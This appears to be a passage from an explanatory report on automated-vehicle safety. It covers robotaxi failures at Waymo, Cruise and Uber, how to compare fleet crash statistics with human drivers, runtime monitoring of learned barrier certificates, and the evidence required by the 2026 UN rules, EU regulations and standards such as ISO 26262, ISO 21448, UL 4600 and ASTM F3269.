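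Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways on 25 June. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. None of the 11 events caused a collision, so a record of only crashes would not include them.

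Waymo issued another recall after a car moved off without a signal from a police officer directing traffic and collided with another vehicle. The car had correctly stopped for the officer, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The car moved off once those vehicles had cleared.

In all three crashes, the software lost important information about a person. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions, Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian it had followed for more than half a minute, and Waymo's did not retain the officer's command. Engineers could test for all three faults by removing a label or detection from a recording for a few seconds and checking whether the car still allows for the person.

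### Comparing the fleet with human drivers

These failures have to be weighed against a large amount of driving. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites Waymo's claim of 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

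Such percentages need confidence intervals because serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious-injury crashes over the same distance and the fleet had two. That is a 90% reduction, but the 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be from 64% to 99%. This is strong evidence of an improvement if the estimate of 20 is right.

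The human benchmark should come from the same cities, types of road, times of day and weather as the fleet's driving, and should count the same kinds of crash, including those that human drivers do not report. A fleet that avoids heavy rain looks too safe when compared with an average that includes it. Avoiding freeways has the opposite effect, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

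*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports 47 actual and simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. None involved leaving the road or hitting a fixed object, while nationally those types make up 20% of collisions and 27% of fatal ones. The two records are not directly comparable, because the Waymo cars drove only on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph and stayed off them in heavy rain and dust storms, while the national figures cover all roads and weather. The Waymo record was also too short to show that the cars would not hit fixed objects, and a Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix in 2024.

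The dispute over school buses has the same problem. Waymo told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week and perform better than human drivers, who it said had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That total doesn't give a violation rate without the number of stopped buses those drivers met. It would mean one violation in 100 encounters if they met a million a year, but one in 1,000 if they met ten million. In November 2025, the Austin school district had already asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. A district spokesperson said Waymo refused.

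Crash counts can also fail to reveal false interventions. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated driving before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The driver behind may have been at fault in every case, but engineers would still need to check whether the test car had braked unnecessarily.

### What a good record leaves untested

Even a perfectly matched comparison measures the whole system rather than the safety model alone. A car may crash rarely because its planner seldom creates danger, in which case the safety model is seldom needed.

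Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a serious crash, and the planner makes a dangerous mistake once every 50 million miles. The monitor has had to act only twice. A monitor that fails three times out of four would have a 6% chance of succeeding both times, so the record barely rules it out. If an update raises the planner's rate to one dangerous mistake every million miles, that monitor would fail about 75 times in the next 100 million miles.

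Cruise counted the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Those miles provided some evidence about how often its cars hit people, but little or none about what the cars would do with someone underneath.

### Records that test the safety model itself

Operator interventions are more informative than miles driven. Most of Schwall and colleagues' data came from cars with a trained operator, who could take over as a monitor's fallback would. After each takeover, Waymo used counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened without it. More than 99.9% of these simulations ended without contact. The rest added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 real ones, and five of the eight most severe contacts were simulated.

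These results depend on how the simulated road users behave. If the simulated car brakes where the operator did not, the simulation must also model how the driver behind reacts. Waymo used a model that gives a single response to each situation, and a simulated driver who reacted more slowly might have caused more collisions. Waymo ran the software version that was in the car at the time, since newer versions had benefited from lessons from the same events.

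The same method can be applied to a runtime monitor. Suppose a monitor intervenes 1,000 times and replays give these results:

| | Intervention needed | Intervention not needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor intervened | 40 | 960 |
| Monitor did not intervene | 10 | All other driving |

The monitor's own log contains only the first row, so it shows that 96% of the interventions were false but not that the monitor missed ten of the 50 dangerous events. To find those, engineers need records of near misses in which the monitor did not intervene, preferably from a source that does not share its sensors. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded passing vehicles, so they could show violations that a car's own software had failed to recognise.

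A collision can be useful evidence about a safety model even if the monitor acted. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but hit a child who had run out between queuing vehicles, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. To judge the safety model, engineers would need to know when the child became visible, how quickly the car braked and whether a lower speed past the queue would have prevented the impact. If the car braked as quickly as it could, the safety model may have allowed too high a speed beside parked or queuing vehicles.

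Engineers should also record every violated assumption, even when no danger results. Examples include a car ahead braking harder than a safe-distance rule allows for, and perception software reclassifying an object or losing track of a person. By counting reclassifications on ordinary drives, Uber could have discovered that its software was repeatedly discarding movement histories.

### Auditing a learned safety certificate

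Some assumptions are statistical, so a single event cannot disprove them. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to accumulate evidence while a machine is running.

A barrier certificate is a function *B* that gives each state a score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next:

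$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] \le B(x_t)$$

If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting score. A machine with a starting score of 0.05 is therefore at least 95% likely to stay safe. When engineers train a neural network to provide *B*, the last condition may hold on the training data but fail elsewhere.

The monitor tests this condition by making imaginary bets that the score will rise. It starts with one unit of money and updates the total *M* after each step:

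$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big)$$

The size of the bet, λ, depends only on what has already happened. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance that *M* ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 20 times its starting value.

Suppose the score repeatedly climbs from 0.1 to 0.2 and falls back. A simple monitor that compares the current score with the starting score never measures more than a doubling. A monitor that bets the maximum during each climb and nothing during each fall doubles its money with each climb and raises the alarm on the fifth. Cao and colleagues' method approximates this by betting more when recent scores have been rising.

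They tested it on a robot arm with a learned controller and three tasks, such as opening a drawer. The arm counted as unsafe if it left a set workspace. They injected six faults. Three rotated the movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, one combined the 90-degree rotation with a fault that ignored small commands, and two pushed the arm with a force of 10 or 25 newtons. Ten starting positions for each combination of task and fault gave 180 runs. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints.

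| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 |
| Lower at the start | 27% | 19 of 180 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Higher at the start | 10% | 65 of 180 |

The best result used a threshold with a much weaker guarantee against false alarms, although there were none in the runs without a fault. Many of the remaining failures happened quickly. In some runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Stopping also didn't help complete the tasks, and only 10 of the faulty runs succeeded with the monitor, compared with 12 without it.

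Cao and colleagues then used the recorded runs to correct the controller. Unsafe runs fell to one and completed tasks rose to 101. They tested the correction from the same starting positions, so the result is not evidence that it would work for new faults.

An alarm means that the evidence for the certificate no longer holds, not that an accident is coming. In one of the simpler simulated systems, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, and none became unsafe. The alarms were correct because the certificate was invalid, but an operator who judged the monitor by accidents would have called them all false.

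The guarantee also applies to one run at a time. A fleet that made 10,000 trips a day with α at 5% could have up to 500 false alarms daily. To keep the chance of any false alarm that day below 5%, the fleet would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 200,000, which would make the monitor slower to detect real faults.

The method calculates *B* from the machine's estimate of its state, so any error in that estimate carries over into *B*. If perception loses track of a pedestrian, as it did in San Francisco, the score may stay low while the car drives over her. Cao and colleagues leave to future work the case of machines that can observe only part of their surroundings.

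## What evidence do regulators and standards ask for?

An authority has to decide whether a new vehicle may go on sale before crash investigations and fleet records are available, so it needs evidence that the manufacturer can supply. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first worldwide rules on what that evidence should be for fully automated vehicles.

### The UN rules of 2026

The forum adopted the same requirements in two votes, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The first vote, under a 1958 agreement, produced UN Regulation 185. Once one member country has approved a vehicle under this regulation, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China, which do not belong to that agreement, were among 13 countries that voted to add the requirements to a 1998 agreement as a global technical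 regulation. The 1998 agreement does not require countries to recognise one another's approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country uses its own process to adopt some or all of the text into national law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. It will therefore probably take effect at the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the date as "roughly one month" after the vote.

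The rules contain few pass marks. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that they rely less on strict test methods than on the manufacturer's own safety work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of UN vehicle rulemaking. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes four main duties:

- The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures that governs safety from development to use on the road. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.
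- It must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The authority judges whether each test environment is suitable and can require more tests.
- It must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk.
- It must monitor its vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis.

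Under the draft, manufacturers would notify authorities promptly of critical events and report periodically on wider trends. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants US reports to include the miles driven and whether a remote assistant was involved. Mileage figures would make it possible to calculate incident rates, which are missing from disputes like the one over school buses in Austin. Recording remote assistance would help identify cases like the one in which an assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer.

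The draft also set some firm rules for vehicle behaviour. One required a vehicle to stay where it was after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. That rule would have forbidden the Cruise robotaxi's attempt to pull over in San Francisco. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objects that such an agent may take a long time to arrive.

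### One braking test, on a track and in simulation

Manufacturers can run far more scenarios in simulation than on a track, so a safety case may depend heavily on the simulator. The rules therefore require evidence that the "toolchain" (the simulator and its models, data and supporting software) is credible. For example, engineers who want to use a toolchain to show that a car can stop for a stationary obstacle might repeat the test on a track.

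They first state the simulation's scope and limits. This simulation covers straight-line braking by one model of car on dry asphalt, at 10 to 25 m/s, but not wet roads or overheated brakes. A proposed amendment to the global technical regulation would require such a statement for every toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The European Commission's proposed guidance would hold authorities to the same limits when they use a toolchain for their own checks, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

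The engineers then enter the input data and record where each figure came from. With a response time of 0.4 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s stops in

$$20 \times 0.4 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7} = 36.6 \text{ metres}$$

On the track, ten stops average 38.1 metres, 1.5 metres longer than in the simulation. The simulated brakes reach full force instantly, but the real ones take 0.15 seconds, which accounts for the difference.

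After the engineers add this delay, the simulation matches the track results. Because they adjusted the model to fit those ten stops, they need to compare it with new track runs, using an error limit they set beforehand, such as 1 metre. At 25 m/s, the corrected simulation predicts a stop in 56.5 metres and the new runs average 56.9 metres, so it passes.

The engineers also have to account for uncertainty. If braking varies between 6.6 and 7.4 m/s² between runs, the stopping distance at 25 m/s ranges from 54.1 to 59.2 metres. Suppose the car detects an obstacle 58 metres away. With average braking it stops 1.5 metres short, but with the weakest braking it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. If the safety case included only the average run, the car would appear to pass.

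Finally, the engineers record which version of the simulator produced each result, and repeat the comparison when the simulator or the car changes. For example, if a new version of the simulator runs the brake software ten times a second instead of a hundred, a brake command may arrive almost 0.1 seconds later. At 25 m/s, this adds more than 2 metres to the stopping distance, which is over the permitted error.

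These track runs validate only the simulated brakes. The engineers need other comparisons to check whether the simulated camera detects the obstacle as early as the real one, and whether simulated drivers cut in as real drivers do.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the draft's simulation requirements too prescriptive, partly because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also complains that the requirements do not define how much validation is sufficient. The second complaint is stronger, because the engineers in the braking example chose the 1-metre limit themselves, and the same simulation would have failed under a limit of 0.3 metres. Experts who discussed using virtual tests in other vehicle regulations at a workshop in May 2026 still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of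 Virtual Testing* (2026).

### A careful driver without a formula

The rules require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Regulation 157, with its two driver models, uses the same standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the draft guidance for the new rules uses this driver only as a general comparator. Each manufacturer explains how it has defined and applied the concept, taking national differences into account. It may use a reference driver, as Waymo does with NIEON, a "behaviour-based" approach, or both. The behaviour-based approach presumably means specifying how a careful driver behaves and checking that the vehicle does the same. The guidance does not favour any approach by default.

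The choice between the two models in Regulation 157 can decide whether a vehicle passes, because they disagree about which crashes are preventable. A manufacturer has to explain its choice, but it could still pick the model that makes its car look best.

Industry and consumer advocates both criticise the comparator. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that nobody can currently measure it, and that writing it into law too early could create ambiguity. Consumer Reports considers it a sound general idea but insufficient without objective criteria.

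The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That would be about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. Authorities that receive applications before the guidance is adopted will have only a draft to work from.

### The EU's rules for shuttles and parking

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This may be easier to satisfy than the UN's benchmark, because manual drivers include tired and distracted people. But the EU regulation gives authorities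 more to check against, including parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging simulation results.

Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under these rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for unlimited numbers of self-parking vehicles and adds requirements for them. They may not exceed 30 km/h, and they must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path.

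Under the amendment, the manufacturer specifies the safety distance, the maximum speed and the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can add scenarios. In one test, the object stands just beyond the foot of a downward ramp, so the vehicle has to brake on the slope.

That test can reveal a safety distance that is too short. At 30 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², a vehicle stops in about 10 metres on the flat. Down a 15% slope, gravity reduces the braking by about 1.5 m/s², and the vehicle needs almost 12 metres. A safety distance of 11 metres would be enough on the flat but too short on the slope. The tests are less likely to reveal that the manufacturer chose the wrong object. If it specified a standing child, the vehicle could pass without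 anyone checking whether it stops for a crawling toddler.

### Three standards for a car's decisions

The EU regulation separates hazards caused by a malfunction from those caused by a design that works as intended but is inadequate. Engineers look to technical standards for more detailed methods, using ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for inadequate designs.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could control it. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and level D requires the most rigorous development. For example, brake failure in motorway traffic is a level D hazard for a driverless car because it could be fatal, the car is often in such traffic, and nobody is at the wheel to take over.

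The standard allows engineers to divide a level D requirement between two independent components. They can assign level D to a runtime monitor and develop the planner under ordinary quality management. This split suits the separate monitors described earlier. But if the monitor and planner share a perception system, engineers may be unable to show that the two are independent.

ISO 26262 would cover the first section's example of a processor too overloaded to check the gap on time. It is not designed to address whether a one-second gap is too short for a heavily loaded car, because nothing has malfunctioned in that case.

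ISO 21448 covers that second problem. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or a pickup towed backwards, that expose a weakness in the design. The weakness may be in the specification itself, which might, for example, set too short a gap. They verify the planning algorithm as well as the sensors, test known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to set and justify their own targets, for example with a risk budget like BMW's.

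UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and lists topics the case must address, including prediction, planning and machine learning. It does not set a pass mark for driving performance. Independent assessors review the safety case. Manufacturers also track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold. One indicator might be how often the car in front brakes harder than a safe-distance rule assumes.

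### Bounding a complex function in an aircraft

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for runtime assurance, lets developers use a function too complex to verify by conventional means if simpler components keep its behaviour within safe limits. This is a Simplex design. Developers must verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, or "recovery function", as rigorously as the aircraft requires, but they can accept weaker evidence for the complex function.

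Suppose a neural network flies a fixed-wing survey drone at 20 m/s, and the recovery function turns the drone back when it comes within 50 metres of the edge of its permitted area. The developers do not have to predict what the network will do, but they do have to show that 50 metres is enough. In still air, a drone that banks at 45 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of

$$\frac{v^2}{g \tan 45^\circ} = \frac{20^2}{9.81} \approx 41 \text{ metres}$$

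It therefore stays inside the area. With a wind of 10 m/s blowing towards the edge, it would travel about 78 metres before it began to move away, so the 50-metre limit is too short. Verifying the software would not reveal this error.

This approach is harder to take with a car. The edge of the drone's area is a line on a map, and the developers can measure how the drone turns. The safe limits for a car also depend on what other road users do, so its developers need evidence about those road users as well as the car.

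### Where validation enters a safety case

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safety case in enough detail to show where each model needs validation. The main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Engineers support this with two narrower claims, that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside that context.

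The argument for safety within the operating context has several stages:

1. Engineers define the operating context, which includes a model of the operating domain, and validate that model.
2. They analyse the system's decisions, identify hazardous scenarios and validate the list.
3. They write a "safe operating concept", the requirements and limits that should keep those hazards under control, and validate it.
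4. They turn the concept into detailed safety requirements, validate these, and verify that the design and the finished system satisfy them.

The operating-domain model comes first because all the later stages rely on it. Suppose the model for a motorway car limits other vehicles' braking to 8 m/s², when some can reach 10. The list of hazardous scenarios would then omit braking above 8 m/s². In the earlier safe-distance example, the engineers would require a gap of 42 metres when the car needs 53, and verification would confirm that the car keeps 42 metres.

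Hawkins and colleagues guard against this by marking an "assurance claim point" where the operating context enters the argument. There, engineers have to argue separately, with evidence, that the context is adequate. For the braking figure, the evidence could be records of how hard vehicles brake on the motorways where the car will operate.

SACE covers only the work done before a system goes into service, and it assumes that somebody has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means.

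### Which documents require validation of the safety model?

| Document | Evidence about decisions | Validation of the safety model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN rules | A safety case for the whole driving system | Not a separate duty |
| EU regulation and amendment | Scenario tests and the manufacturer's safety concept | Partial; a parking test can reveal a short safety distance |
| ISO 26262 | Correct behaviour despite faults | Limited; the focus is on malfunctions |
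| ISO 21448 | Weaknesses in the specification and the planning algorithm | Included, but engineers set the targets |
| UL 4600 | An argument that covers prediction and planning | Part of the overall safety case |
| ASTM F3269 | A verified monitor, switch and recovery function | Needed to justify the monitor's limits |
| SACE | Validated hazards, operating concept and requirements | A separate activity for the safe operating concept |

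SACE comes closest to requiring separate validation, because its safe operating concept is a kind of safety model. But SACE is guidance that manufacturers are free to ignore. The UN rules require a manufacturer to show that its simulator is credible, but none of the four duties requires the same for the safety model inside the vehicle. The manufacturer could rely on good results for the whole vehicle, which may be weak evidence about a monitor that has rarely had to intervene.

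### Should regulators prescribe a method?

One argument for a prescribed method is that, under the 1958 agreement, if one authority accepts a weak safety case, the vehicle can be sold in every country that applies the regulation. Switzerland asked whether the provision on authorities' competence also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle, and the United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A common method would make it easier for the other countries to see what that authority had accepted.

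A prescribed method would also leave less to the manufacturer's judgement. Consumer Reports warns that in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" unless someone independent evaluates it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal from the engineering society SAE would let authorities request evidence about scenarios that the manufacturer had left out. Assessors would have to notice the omissions for this to help.

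The main argument against prescribing a method is that the method may be wrong. If regulators had permitted only Regulation 157's fixed-delay driver model, they would have made its slow reactions in urgent cut-ins part of the standard. Designs also differ, so one method may not suit them all. Engineers can test the braking figure in a safe-distance rule, but a single neural network that turns images into a path may contain no such figure. AAMVA (2026), which represents US motor vehicle administrators, prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

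These objections are strong against requiring a single driver model or formula, but weaker against requiring a common list of what manufacturers must report. The simulation requirements already work this way, since manufacturers can use any simulator if they document its scope and limits and show that it is credible. Regulators could ask for the same information about a safe-distance rule without prescribing the rule.

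The drafting group has time to consider this. It plans at least two rounds of amendments to the new rules, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
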